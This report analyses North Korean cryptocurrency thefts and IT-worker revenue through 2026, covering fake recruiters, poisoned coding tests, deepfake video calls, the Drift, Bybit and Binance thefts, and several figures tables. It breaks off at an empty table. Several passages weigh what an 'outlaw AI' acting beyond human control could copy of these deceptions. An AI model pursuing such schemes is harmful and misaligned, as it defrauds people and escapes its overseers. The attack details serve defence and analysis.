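On 12 March 2026 the U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on six people and two companies. The main targets were Amnokgang, a North Korean company that manages IT workers abroad, and Nguyen Quang Viet, a Vietnamese businessman. According to the Treasury, Nguyen converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. The MSMT had described what appears to be the same arrangement and found that Amnokgang's IT workers directly earned less than 15% of the money.

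The other targets handled less, at least as far as the Treasury disclosed. Yun Song Guk, who led a team in Laos, made several dozen transactions with another target, worth just over $70,000. Two more had helped Kim Se Un, a North Korean already under sanctions, to open bank accounts. Even counting all of Nguyen's $2.5 million, the disclosed sums come to less than 1% of the $800 million the Treasury cited in the same announcement. Sanctions can force a team to find a new money-changer, but these reached only a small part of the business.

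Official warnings have not ended the scheme either. In July 2026 the State Department and the FBI issued a joint alert with ten allied countries, according to Holland & Knight. A month later, Alger (2026) reported in *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* that an American federal agency had hired a North Korean IT worker. CrowdStrike identified 45 of these operations in March 2026, up from 33 a year earlier, though some of the increase may be due to better detection.

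The FBI issued another notice on 13 October 2026, seventeen days before Binance disclosed its loss. The agency warned that North Koreans were secretly taking jobs at technology and financial companies in the United States and elsewhere to earn money and steal sensitive data. The Straits Times reports that the FBI linked the workers' and hackers' earnings to North Korea's nuclear and military programmes.

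### Wages and thefts compared

In 2024 North Korea stole at least $1.19 billion in cryptocurrency and earned between 30% and 67% of that amount from IT work. The gap has since widened considerably. The American government puts the total stolen in 2025 at more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The Binance theft alone was worth between eight and eighteen years of IT workers' earnings, before subtracting frozen funds and laundering costs.

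Theft is also much less regular than IT work. The MSMT's list has $1.47 billion of thefts in February 2025 and none in April or August. The median theft on the list was worth about $8 million, which the IT workers earn in about a week. Four of the 40 thefts brought in 81% of the money. Without the occasional very large theft, hacking would have earned North Korea less than the upper estimates for IT work.

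TraderTraitor stole far more per person than the leaked team earned, even if it is much larger than reported. With a dozen members, it stole about $120 million a year per member in the period the MSMT covers. A thousand members would reduce that to about $1.5 million, still 17 times what a member of the leaked team earned.

IT work provides dependable income. When a worker loses a job, the team loses only one salary, and the employer has usually paid willingly for work it wanted. But the income grows only as fast as the workforce. At $86,000 a year per worker, North Korea would need nearly 1,200 more trained people to earn another $100 million. An AI system that could run many copies of itself would not have to train new workers, but it would often still need helpers like Chapman.

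## How do the hackers get inside a cryptocurrency firm?

North Korea's hackers usually get into a cryptocurrency firm by deceiving somebody who works there or at one of its suppliers, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, a review of the thefts from 2016 to early 2026. They rarely get in by finding a fault in the firm's code. The victim may think they are applying for a job or fixing a broken microphone. Most of these deceptions happen entirely over the internet, so an outlaw AI could in principle attempt them, but one of the largest thefts of 2026 relied on people who attended conferences in person.

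### Why the hackers go after people

Breaking the cryptography isn't a realistic alternative. The best known general method for working out a Bitcoin or Ethereum private key from its public key takes about 10³⁸ steps on a non-quantum computer. At a billion billion steps a second, that would take trillions of years.

Faults in smart contracts are a more practical target, and many other thieves exploit them. But each fault is different and becomes useless once somebody fixes it, while a fake job offer that fools one engineer will probably fool others.

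Some thefts don't fit this pattern. In April 2026 hackers took about $292 million from a bridge belonging to KelpDAO, a DeFi project. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) explains that the hackers took over two of the computers that supplied the bridge with data about another blockchain, then overwhelmed the uncompromised ones with traffic. The bridge relied on a single verifier, which accepted false data from the two computers and released the coins without anyone at KelpDAO having to approve the payment. TRM does not explain how the hackers got into the two computers, so they may still have deceived somebody to do it.

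### The recruiter with a coding test

In 2022 a recruiter on LinkedIn approached engineers at Sky Mavis, the company behind the online game Axie Infinity. One senior engineer went through several interviews and received an offer. The document setting out his pay contained spyware. Sky Mavis ran the Ronin bridge, where withdrawals needed approval from five of nine computers called validators. The spyware gave the hackers control of four validators, and they got the fifth through an old permission that nobody had revoked. They took about $625 million, and nobody noticed for six days.

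The hackers now often send programmers a coding test instead of a document. Tests are a normal part of hiring, and the hackers may hold several rounds of interviews before sending one. The candidate downloads a project to work on, and hidden code in it infects the computer.

An employer has little chance of stopping this, because few people tell their boss they are looking for another job. JFrog, a software security company, recommends opening such tests only in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, and never on a work laptop (Network Security Magazine, *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto*). Some employees will ignore this advice, so a firm also has to limit how much damage one infected laptop can do.

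### DMM Bitcoin and its wallet supplier

Hackers stole about 4,500 bitcoin, worth $308 million, from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin on 31 May 2024. They got in through Ginco, which supplied the exchange's wallet software. The FBI, the US Defense Department's cyber crime centre and Japan's National Police Agency described the theft in a joint statement that December.

In late March a TraderTraitor hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted a Ginco employee who had access to the company's wallet management system. The hacker sent a link to a supposed pre-employment test on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The employee copied the test's code to a personal GitHub page, and the hackers gained initial access.

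From mid-May the hackers used the employee's session cookies, small files that keep a person logged in to a website, to impersonate the employee and enter Ginco's unencrypted communications system. Later that month somebody at DMM requested a genuine transfer. The three agencies said the hackers likely altered that request so that the bitcoin went to their own addresses.

Passwords and security codes failed here because a website asks for them at login, and a stolen cookie makes the hacker appear to be already logged in. DMM's staff had little reason to be suspicious, since one of them really had asked for a transfer. Sessions that expire quickly and work on only one device would have made the cookies less useful. The stronger defence is for the exchange to check the destination and amount on a separate device that the supplier doesn't control.

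DMM's parent group paid for replacement bitcoin so that customers didn't lose money, but the exchange closed and transferred its accounts to a competitor in March 2025. By then the hackers had also robbed Bybit, after infecting the computer of a developer at Safe, which provided Bybit's wallet software.

### The infected trading application

The name TraderTraitor originally referred to a set of malicious applications that the FBI, the Treasury and the American cybersecurity agency CISA described in a joint advisory in April 2022. The hackers sent employees of cryptocurrency firms messages that offered well-paid jobs and encouraged them to download the applications, presented as tools for trading or predicting prices. The applications had professional-looking websites, but their apparent update function fetched malware.

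The targets included exchanges, games companies, venture capital funds and wealthy individuals, according to RTTNews. Citrine Sleet, another North Korean group, has used fake trading applications since at least 2018.

This trick exploits a good habit, since security staff routinely tell employees to install updates. It works when employees can install any software on a computer that also has access to the firm's wallets. A firm can prevent that by allowing only approved software and keeping separate computers for signing transactions.

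### The investor on a video call

On 12 November 2026 the FBI warned about a scheme it calls FaceStealer, which had brought in more than $400 million over 18 months. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) attributes the scheme to the group the MSMT calls CryptoCore. CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* reports that the FBI treats FaceStealer as separate from the Binance theft.

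The hackers first take over the account of somebody the target knows, then use it to suggest a call to catch up or discuss an investment. Their message may refer to earlier conversations. The link for the call leads to a convincing copy of Zoom or Microsoft Teams. When the call begins, the target sees the acquaintance's face, often alongside several other people.

The faces on the call are recordings of earlier victims. The hackers send a chat message in the acquaintance's name, saying that the others can't hear the target and offering a fix that installs malware. The fake site meanwhile records the target's webcam, so the hackers can use that footage to deceive the target's contacts. They have also begun to make deepfakes of well-known people in the industry, but still rely overwhelmingly on stolen footage.

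Hackers tried this on a reporter at Fortune (2026). Taylor Monahan, a security researcher who helped the reporter identify them, has worked with colleagues on hundreds of similar cases. According to Network Security Magazine, the security firm Arctic Wolf identified 677 targets in 58 countries, more than 80% of them founders or top executives.

FaceStealer also suggests that lists of major thefts miss a lot of money. It brought in about $22 million a month, whereas CryptoCore's thefts on the MSMT's list total only $82 million over 21 months. The two periods overlap by only a few months, so the group may have become more successful. But many of its victims are individuals, whose losses are less likely to make such a list. The hackers also sometimes wait over a year before emptying a victim's wallet, so some victims may not yet know they have been hacked.

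The same trick nearly gave the hackers access to a huge number of other computers. Earlier in 2026 they persuaded the maintainer of a popular open-source library, free code that programmers build into their own software, to run the fix. They then used his access to add malicious code that would download along with the library. People download the library tens of millions of times a week, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen webcam clips of 900+ victims feed North Korea’s $400 million fake* (2026), but somebody caught the attack quickly.

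FaceStealer has made some of the older safety advice out of date. The FBI (2024) suggested confirming a stranger's identity through a live video call on a different application, which still works if the target sets up the call, but not if the hackers supply the link. The newer advice is to join through the official application, confirm the meeting by another route such as a phone call, and never run a script to fix a meeting. The FBI also tells people to leave the camera off until they have had a two-way conversation with the person who invited them. This mostly protects their friends, because it keeps the hackers from getting footage to use in the next call.

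### The hired insider

Employers give their IT workers logins, so workers who steal from them don't need to trick anyone into opening a file. The Justice Department's *Four North Koreans Charged in Nearly $1 Million Cryptocurrency Theft Scheme* describes one group that allegedly stole over $900,000 this way.

In a much larger case, the blockchain game Munchables lost about $62 million in March 2024 after a developer on its team deployed a malicious contract. The MSMT lists no IT-worker theft of that size, possibly because the developer returned the money.

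The hiring check is usually the one that fails. The FBI (2025) recommends doing as much of the hiring and onboarding as possible in person. A firm can also require a second programmer to review any code that controls customers' money, which helps against dishonest employees of any nationality.

### Drift Protocol and the meetings in person

Drift Protocol, an exchange run by smart contracts on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026 to people its staff had met several times. According to a preliminary account Drift published a few days later, a group claiming to represent a trading firm approached its contributors, the people who build and run the exchange, at a major conference in autumn 2025. Members of the group were technically fluent and had professional backgrounds that Drift could verify. Over the next six months they met contributors at other conferences in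 several countries.

They also behaved like real customers. In December and January they set up a vault (a pooled trading account) on Drift and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They asked detailed questions and shared links to software they said they were building, as trading firms normally do. One contributor may have infected a computer by copying the group's code, and another by installing a test version of its supposed wallet application. The group's chat messages and malware disappeared during the theft.

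A Security Council of five people, each with a key, controlled Drift's most important settings. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds, but a feature called a durable nonce, meant for people who sign on offline devices, keeps it valid indefinitely. According to TRM, between 23 and 30 March the hackers got council members to sign transactions that looked routine but would hand over administrative control.

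On 27 March, five days before the theft, the council's rules changed. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says the attackers made the change, while TRM and Rekt's *Drift Protocol* say Drift did. Rekt adds that Drift had planned the change, and that it replaced four of the five signers and cut the number of approvals needed from three to two. TRM notes that the new rules had no delay between approval and execution. It seems more likely that Drift made the change, which would mean it weakened its own defences.

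The hackers had meanwhile created a coin called CarbonVote Token and raised its price by trading it with themselves. On 1 April they used the signed transactions to take control of Drift, made it accept the token as collateral, switched off its withdrawal limits and borrowed real coins against the token. They made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

Four Pillars blames the theft on Drift's low approval threshold and lack of other safeguards. The hackers did not exploit a flaw in Drift's code or steal a signer's key. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, recommends requiring a majority of key holders to approve major changes and a delay of 24 to 72 hours before they take effect. If Drift had required a third approval, the hackers would have had to deceive one more person. The delay would probably have helped more, because it would have given Drift at least a day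 to notice a change of control that nobody had intended to approve.

Drift says the people its contributors met were intermediaries with carefully built identities, not North Korean nationals. TRM thinks this may be the first North Korean cryptocurrency theft to involve such meetings. It isn't publicly known whether the intermediaries understood who they were working for. To copy this theft, an outlaw AI would also need people to meet targets on its behalf.

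### Months of preparation, minutes of theft

| Theft | First known step | Coins or money taken | Time between | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank | Emails to staff, January 2015 | February 2016 | About a year | $81 million |
| DMM Bitcoin | Message to Ginco employee, March 2024 | May 2024 | About two months | $308 million |
| Bybit | Infection of Safe developer's computer, 4 February 2025 | 21 February 2025 | 17 days | About $1.5 billion |
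| Drift | Conference meeting, autumn 2025 | 1 April 2026 | About six months | $285 million |

The biggest of these thefts had the shortest known preparation, although the hackers must have chosen and approached the Safe developer before they infected the computer. Longer preparation evidently doesn't guarantee a larger theft. The amount stolen depends more on how much money the deceived person can reach.

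Even six months of work is cheap compared with the proceeds. Suppose the Drift operation took 20 people, each costing $20,000 a month including travel, and the hackers lost their whole $1 million deposit. The operation would have cost $3.4 million, or about 1.2% of what they stole. At that cost, they could fail about 80 times for every success and still break even, before laundering costs and any fall in the value of the coins. The staffing figures are guesses, and nobody outside North Korea knows how many attempts fail. But the estimate would have to be badly wrong for money to be the main obstacle. Finding someone with the right access and keeping up a false identity for months without a mistake are harder than funding the operation.

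## Which thefts are on the record, and how large were they?

North Korea stole about $12.8 billion in 100 cryptocurrency thefts between 2017 and the end of October 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* (2026). Most were small. The table below lists the main thefts and some that investigators are less sure about.

The amounts are market values at about the time of each theft, which can shift within days. TRM valued the Binance coins at $6.36 billion when the thieves moved them and $6.23 billion soon afterwards, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026). The Ronin coins were worth about $540 million when hackers took them, but the usual figure of $620 million is their value six days later, when the company announced the loss.

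In the last column, "firm" means at least one government has publicly blamed North Korea. "Probable" means the blame comes from United Nations experts, the victim or its supplier, or companies that trace cryptocurrency, such as TRM, Chainalysis and Elliptic. "Suspected" means the evidence is preliminary or the tracing companies seem to disagree. The amounts for Atomic Wallet and DMM Bitcoin are the FBI's, as listed in Free Press Journal's *Who is TraderTraitor, The North Korean Hacking Unit*. The amounts for PlayDapp, WazirX and Radiant are the MSMT's, from Protos' *CHART* (2025).

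| Date | Victim | Amount | Type of target | Who blames North Korea | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Bithumb, Coinis and Yapizon (later Youbit) | About $14 million, plus 17% of Youbit's assets | South Korean exchanges | United Nations experts | Probable |
| January 2018 | Coincheck | About $530 million | Japanese exchange | Group-IB, a security company | Disputed |
| November 2019 | Upbit | About $50 million | South Korean exchange | South Korean police | Firm |
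| September 2020 | KuCoin | About $280 million | Exchange | Chainalysis | Suspected |
| March 2022 | Ronin | About $620 million | Bridge | FBI | Firm |
| June 2022 | Harmony | About $100 million | Bridge | FBI | Firm |
| June 2023 | Atomic Wallet | $100 million | Individuals' wallets | FBI | Firm |
| February 2024 | PlayDapp | $290 million on paper | Games platform | MSMT | Firm |
| May 2024 | DMM Bitcoin | $308 million | Japanese exchange | FBI and Japanese police | Firm |
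| July 2024 | WazirX | $235 million | Indian exchange | MSMT | Firm |
| October 2024 | Radiant Capital | $50 million | DeFi lender | MSMT | Firm |
| February 2025 | Bybit | $1.46 billion | Exchange | FBI | Firm |
| November 2025 | Upbit | About $30 million | South Korean exchange | South Korean officials | Suspected |
| 1 April 2026 | Drift | $285 million | DeFi exchange | TRM Labs | Probable |
| 18 April 2026 | KelpDAO | $292 million | Bridge | TRM Labs and LayerZero | Probable |
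| 24 September 2026 | Bitget | $387.5 million | Exchange | Bitget, TRM and Elliptic | Probable |
| 29 October 2026 | Binance | $6.36 billion | Exchange | FBI, TRM and Chainalysis | Firm |

### The doubtful cases

The dispute over who robbed Coincheck matters most because the theft was so large. Group-IB blamed North Korea in 2018, but the Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported the next year that malware on employees' computers was a kind associated with Russian-speaking hackers. Coincheck would be the fourth-largest theft in the table, yet it is not among the five thefts that TRM names as the source of most of the money.

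Fortune (2021) described North Korea's role in the $280 million KuCoin theft as only "suspected", and TRM still doesn't seem to count it. TRM attributes 7% of the money lost to cryptocurrency hacks in 2020 to North Korea. If that 7% included KuCoin, worldwide losses that year would have been at least $4 billion, matching or beating 2022, which Fortune (2023) called a record year at nearly $4 billion.

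The $290 million figure for the PlayDapp theft is much higher than the hackers' real takings. They gained the power to create the platform's token and made about 1.8 billion, several times as many as had existed before. The figure is that number multiplied by the market price, but nobody could have sold so many tokens at anything like that price.

Taylor Monahan, the researcher who has worked on hundreds of fake-video-call cases, disputes several of the MSMT's smaller attributions, including SwissBorg and UwU Lend. Protos reports that she also thinks the MSMT blamed North Korea for the wrong one of two thefts from the Turkish exchange BtcTurk. SwissBorg and UwU Lend together account for about $61 million, or 2% of the MSMT's total. Errors of this size would hardly change the estimated total, whereas the attribution of Coincheck alone could change the total before 2022 by a third or more.

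### Ronin and the turn to bridges

Before 2022, North Korea's biggest known thefts were from exchanges, but the Ronin bridge was a richer target than most exchanges. Sky Mavis had built Ronin as a separate blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. To use it, players locked ether or dollar stablecoins in the bridge on Ethereum. By March 2022 the bridge held hundreds of millions of dollars.

The hackers got into Sky Mavis with a fake job offer. The company ran four of the bridge's nine validators, so the hackers should have been one signature short of the five they needed.

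The fifth came from a shortcut the company took in November 2021, when the game's popularity was straining its systems. The Axie DAO, an organisation of the game's users, ran another validator and gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended the following month, but the permission still worked on 23 March 2022, when the hackers approved two withdrawals, one of 173,600 ether and one of 25.5 million USDC, a stablecoin.

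Requiring five of nine signatures adds little protection if a thief can get all five by breaking into one company, as happened at Ronin. Sky Mavis later raised the requirement to eight signatures, which forces a thief to compromise other organisations too.

Three months after Ronin, hackers took about $100 million from Harmony's bridge, which needed only two of five signatures. In 2023 North Korea's large thefts shifted back towards exchanges and other companies that hold customers' coins. TRM Labs' *North Korea and the Industrialization of Cryptocurrency Theft* suggests that these companies were easier to attack through their staff and suppliers. The hackers also continued to attack bridges, as in the KelpDAO theft.

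### KelpDAO and its single verifier

KelpDAO issues a token called rsETH to people who deposit ether with it. Its bridge lets them use the token on other blockchains. When someone moves rsETH back to Ethereum, the bridge destroys the tokens on the other blockchain and releases the same number from its reserve.

The bridge's contract on Ethereum cannot read the other blockchain, so it relies on a verifier to confirm that the tokens there have been destroyed. The verifier gets its information from several computers that follow the other blockchain. On 18 April 2026, two of these computers, which the hackers had taken over, falsely reported that a large amount of rsETH had been destroyed, and the bridge released about 116,500 rsETH.

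The bridge used software from the company LayerZero, which lets a project require several independent verifiers to agree. According to TRM Labs, KelpDAO used only one, run by LayerZero itself. KelpDAO blamed the two compromised servers, which it said LayerZero hosted (The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers suspected of $382m crypto heist* (2026)). Both accounts can be right, because LayerZero's servers supplied the false report and KelpDAO's settings meant that no other verifier checked it. A second verifier would probably have stopped the theft, but only if it got its information from different servers.

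LayerZero called its attribution to North Korea preliminary. TRM was more definite because it had traced both the money that funded the attack and the stolen coins.

### Bitget, five weeks before Binance

Hackers broke into a Bitget system that processes withdrawals and used it to forge transaction data, so the exchange's approval process accepted the fraudulent withdrawals, according to Tom's Hardware's *North Korea named as primary suspect in $387 million Bitget crypto hack* (2026). They did not need to steal any private keys, and the hack did not affect the exchange's cold wallets.

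Early outside estimates put Bitget's loss at $170 million to $183 million. Bitget itself announced $351.6 million, then raised the figure to $387.5 million. Gândul's *Jaf de 387,5 milioane de dolari în criptomonede la Bitget* explains that the company had left out coins on the Zcash and TRON blockchains; there were no new withdrawals. A victim may need days to work out what it has lost, so first-day figures for any theft deserve caution.

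Bitget's chief executive, Gracy Chen, blamed North Korea for the theft, citing internet addresses, the hackers' behaviour and blockchain evidence (Greig, *Crypto CEO accuses North Korea of stealing $387 million from Bitget platform*, 2026). Bitget has some interest in saying that an elite state team robbed it, but other evidence supports her claim. Elliptic and TRM separately traced links between the stolen money and wallets from the Bybit and KelpDAO thefts, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole Over $350 Million* (2026). Chainalysis later found that the Binance and Bitget thieves had mixed their coins together, according to inews24's Korean report on Chainalysis's figures (2026).

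### A few thefts make up most of the money

The Binance theft accounts for half of TRM's $12.8 billion total. Together with the thefts from Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin, it makes up $9.1 billion, or 71%. The other 95 thefts average $39 million.

North Korea's largest single theft has also grown quickly, from about $620 million at Ronin to $1.46 billion at Bybit 35 months later and $6.36 billion at Binance 20 months after that.

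The sizes roughly follow a power law. Excluding Coincheck, five thefts in the table took at least $300 million, three at least $600 million, two at least $1.2 billion, and one more than $2.4 billion. Each time the size doubles, the number of thefts at least that large falls by roughly half. The number of thefts of at least *x* dollars is about *C*/*x*^α, where *C* is a constant and α is close to 1.

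When α is 1 or less, the average never settles, because eventually a new theft is large enough to raise it. The Binance theft did this, raising TRM's average from $65 million to $128 million. Five large thefts are far too few to measure α properly, and the pattern must break down at some size because no thief can take more than the victim holds. But the hackers took the equivalent of only about 4% of what Binance held at the end of 2025.

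This concentration also explains why companies can report very different numbers of thefts but similar totals. The security company CertiK counted 263 incidents since 2016, worth $6.75 billion, according to MPost's *The $6.75B Problem*. In April 2026 TRM Labs put the total at just over $6 billion, from far fewer incidents. Most of the extra incidents in CertiK's count must have been small.

Other thieves can also take hundreds of millions of dollars at once. In September 2026 somebody stole $319 million from Liquid Network, a system that exchanges use to move bitcoin, in what was then the year's largest theft (TRM Labs (2026)). TRM evidently doesn't blame North Korea, since its $7.4 billion total for North Korea in 2026 leaves no room for another theft of that size. Other skilled attackers may therefore be capable of thefts on the scale of DMM Bitcoin or KelpDAO, but nobody but North Korea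 is known to have matched the Bybit or Binance thefts.

### Yearly totals

TRM's figures give the following totals for North Korea:

| Year | Amount stolen | Share of all hacking losses |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | About $1.4 billion | 7% in 2020 |
| 2022 | $850 million | 22% |
| 2023 | $600 million to $700 million | 37% |
| 2024 | About $0.7 billion to $0.8 billion | 39% |
| 2025 | About $1.7 billion | 64% |
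| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | 85% |

TRM published the amounts for 2022 and 2023 in January 2024, as reported by The Daily Hodl (2024). The 2025 amount is TRM's figure for the first half of the year, from CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026). The Computer Crime Research Center gives almost the same amount, $1.68 billion, for the whole year but doesn't name its source. The figures for 2017–2021 and 2024 are rough because they come from subtracting the other years from TRM's cumulative totals.

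Chainalysis reports higher figures for the two years before Binance: $1.34 billion in 2024 and $2.02 billion in 2025. The companies count different thefts, so their annual figures and cumulative totals differ.

A Chainalysis analysis republished by Asia Times found that the number of known North Korean thefts fell by 74% in 2025, while their total value rose by 51%. Chainalysis had counted 47 thefts in 2024, which implies about 12 in 2025 and a rise in the average theft from $29 million to nearly $170 million.

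Chainalysis thinks the hackers slow down after a very large theft to focus on laundering. That is plausible, but the rise in value came entirely from the Bybit theft. Without it, North Korea would have stolen about $0.5 billion in 2025, well under half of what it took in 2024. Chainalysis also warns that it may be seeing only the most visible thefts, and it declined to name the other thefts it had counted, according to The Record's *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* (2025).

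The number of thefts seems to have recovered in 2026. Chainalysis puts the year's average theft at $185.65 million, according to inews24. If its total for the year is close to TRM's $7.4 billion, there were about 40 thefts. The hackers carried out the Bitget theft only five weeks before the Binance theft, so a large theft is not reliably followed by a quiet period.

Part-year totals are also a poor guide. By August 2023, TRM had counted about $200 million for the year, and the final figure was at least three times that. In July 2026, it reported that North Korea had stolen $643 million in six months, down from $1.7 billion in the same period of 2025. Two more thefts, from Bitget and Binance, then took more than ten times the six-month total for 2026.

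## How were the two largest thefts, from Bybit and Binance, carried out?

In both thefts, the hackers got the exchange to sign transactions they had chosen. Bybit's staff gave them control of a cold wallet because a web page showed the staff a different transaction from the one they were signing. Binance's automated signing system approved transfers that the hackers had submitted to it. There is no evidence that the hackers stole a private key from either exchange, and guarding the keys did not prevent either theft.

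### The break-in at Bybit's wallet supplier

Bybit kept much of its customers' ether in a cold wallet that used Safe's free and popular multisignature software. To move coins, employees opened Safe's website, read the details of the transfer and signed it with their own keys. Each transfer needed several employees' signatures, according to Netlas' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution*.

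The hackers started by compromising a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February 2025, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. The developer was one of the few people at Safe with high-level access. Safe kept its website's files on Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, and the laptop held session tokens, which are temporary credentials, for that account. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that the hackers used these tokens to get around the extra security checks at login. Nine months earlier, they had used stolen session cookies in a similar way at Ginco, DMM Bitcoin's supplier.

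The hackers then replaced some of the website's program files with altered copies. *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}* (Khan, 2025) reports that the security firm Verichains found the changed files. Everybody who used Safe's website depended on those files, and CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports a warning from Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, that any of Safe's multisignature customers could in theory have been a victim. But the security firm Sygnia found that the hackers had written their script specifically to take over Bybit's wallet, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Robbing smaller customers too would have earned them comparatively little and made detection more likely.

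Thieves had tampered with cryptocurrency software before, and Khan puts the losses in those cases between the high six figures and the low seven figures. This time, the hackers used the method against a customer with more than a billion dollars in one wallet.

### What Bybit's staff signed

On the night of 21 February, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, logged in to approve what looked like a routine transfer of ether between two company accounts, according to Bongshomoy's Bengali report on the theft. The web address was the usual one, and Bybit found no malware on its own computers.

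When an employee proposes a transfer through Safe, the browser puts the destination, the amount and other details into a message. The employee signs the message, and the browser sends it with the signature to a Safe server, as NCC Group's *in depth technical analysis of the bybit hack* explains. The other signers can then load the proposal and add their signatures. The hackers' script changed the message that the employees signed, while the page still showed the genuine transfer.

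The altered transaction gave the hackers control of the wallet. A Safe wallet consists of two smart contracts. One holds the coins and stores the address of the other, which contains the rules for spending them, including how many signatures a payment needs. The transaction replaced that address with the address of a contract the hackers had written. They could then empty the wallet without any more signatures from Bybit. They took about 401,000 ether and some tokens that represent ether, worth about $1.46 billion in total.

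Half an hour after Zhou signed, his chief financial officer phoned to tell him that all the ether was gone.

### Why several signatures did not help

Requiring several signatures should guard against carelessness as well as the theft of a key, because several people look at each transaction. If each of *n* signers independently has a probability *p* of noticing that something is wrong, the probability that all of them miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With three signers who each have a 50% chance of noticing, a false transaction gets through one time in eight, and each additional signer halves that risk.

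The formula fails if the signers all rely on the same information. Bybit's signers all saw the same plausible transfer on the same page, so if one made a mistake, the others were likely to make it too. Adding ten more signers who used that page would have provided almost no extra protection.

The message that each signer's key signed still contained the real transaction. People who manage large sums usually keep their keys on a small separate device with its own screen, but these devices often display a complicated transaction as a long string of code, and few people can tell from it whether they are moving coins or changing the owner of a wallet. Bybit could have required at least one signer to decode the message with software from a different supplier. The hackers would then have had to alter two unrelated programs in the same way.

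### Who was at fault?

Bybit said that its own systems had not been breached and that the theft resulted from the compromise at Safe. The technical evidence for this is good. Bybit released findings from the security firm Sygnia, and Safe hired another firm, Mandiant. Bybit and Safe each had an interest in blaming the other, but both investigations led to a Safe developer's laptop. Some details of the break-in may never be known, because the hackers deleted their malware and the laptop's record of typed commands.

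But Bybit had chosen to protect over a billion dollars with a free product. Zhou admitted that three or four months before the theft, Bybit had noticed that Safe's software did not work fully with another of Bybit's security services, and he said the company should have moved away from Safe. Charles Guillemet, an executive at the wallet maker Ledger, argued that Safe suited hobbyists better than an exchange with billions in customer deposits. Guillemet had a commercial motive, since Ledger sells storage systems to companies, but Zhou's admission supports his argument.

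### How Bybit stayed solvent

Bybit held about $20 billion for its customers, and the hackers took roughly 7% of it. The more urgent problem was that nearly all the stolen coins were ether, so Bybit no longer had enough to cover its customers' ether balances. Buying hundreds of thousands of ether at once would have pushed up the price, and frightened customers were already withdrawing their money.

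Bybit borrowed from other companies and drew on its own reserves to meet the withdrawals, according to Bongshomoy. The loans gave it time to replace the stolen ether gradually. Customers got their money, so the loss fell on Bybit and its owners. Bybit survived partly because its competitors lent to it within hours.

### How the hackers reached Binance's wallet engineers

Binance published an initial report on 3 November 2026, five days after its theft. The report traces the theft to June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet systems team searched for a popular AI coding tool. He installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs, according to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026). The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* cites a person familiar with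 the incident, who said the hackers had put the malicious version in an advertisement that appeared above the real one in search results.

Binance's security staff noticed the problem, replaced the engineer's computer and reset his credentials. But the hackers had already learned what his job was and who else worked on the wallets. Those names were valuable because only a limited number of Binance's engineers have direct access to the wallets.

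In September the hackers approached a different software engineer, who was looking for a new job, through a genuine job-hunting platform. Somebody posing as a project director arranged interviews with a supposed human resources representative and then with the chief executive of a company that did not exist. After a live video screening, the hackers asked the engineer to download some code as a test, which he did on his work computer. Binance admitted that its security software failed to detect the malware hidden in the code.

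On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more computers, which belonged to the engineer from June and a programmer who worked on the wallet software. The role of the AI tool is the least clear part of Binance's account. Companies often connect such tools to many internal systems, and a thief who can give the tool instructions may be able to use those connections. But the hackers may instead have altered the tool itself, since the report refers to "compromised internal AI tooling".

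The June engineer's computer held a token that let its user deploy containers (packages of software) on Binance's servers. Nine days later, the hackers logged into the wallet programmer's computer with credentials they had stolen from the June engineer. They deployed a container and ran a script in it, which started the theft and gave them access to the service that signs transactions for Binance's hot wallets.

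Binance also says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used fake interviews or malicious programming tools, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). If the theft was the only success in 58 attempts, the average haul was about $109 million per attempt. The true failure rate could be quite different, because Binance decides what to count as an attack and may not have detected them all.

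### Twenty minutes on 29 October

An exchange as large as Binance makes too many withdrawals for a person to approve each one. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) reports that the hot wallet at the centre of the theft, Binance 14, had made 18.9 million outgoing transactions. Instead, a signing service normally checks each request against the company's rules and, if it passes, signs it with the wallet's key. An attacker who can get their own requests past those checks can therefore steal from the wallet without seeing the key.

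The Binance hackers prepared for at least 36 hours. They paid for the operation with small sums withdrawn from a mixer, tested their program on two wallets, and rehearsed the final version on a third about four hours before the theft, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*.

The first money left at 20:05. Within four minutes, five Binance wallets had sent 233 million XRP, worth $296 million, to a single address. Solana coins followed shortly after 20:10. At 20:20 the bitcoin wallet paid out 18,270 bitcoin, worth $1.47 billion, and at 20:24 a single Ethereum transaction took about $2.5 billion. TRM calculated the following losses, valued at the time of the theft:

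| Blockchain | Value | Main coins taken |
|---|---|---|
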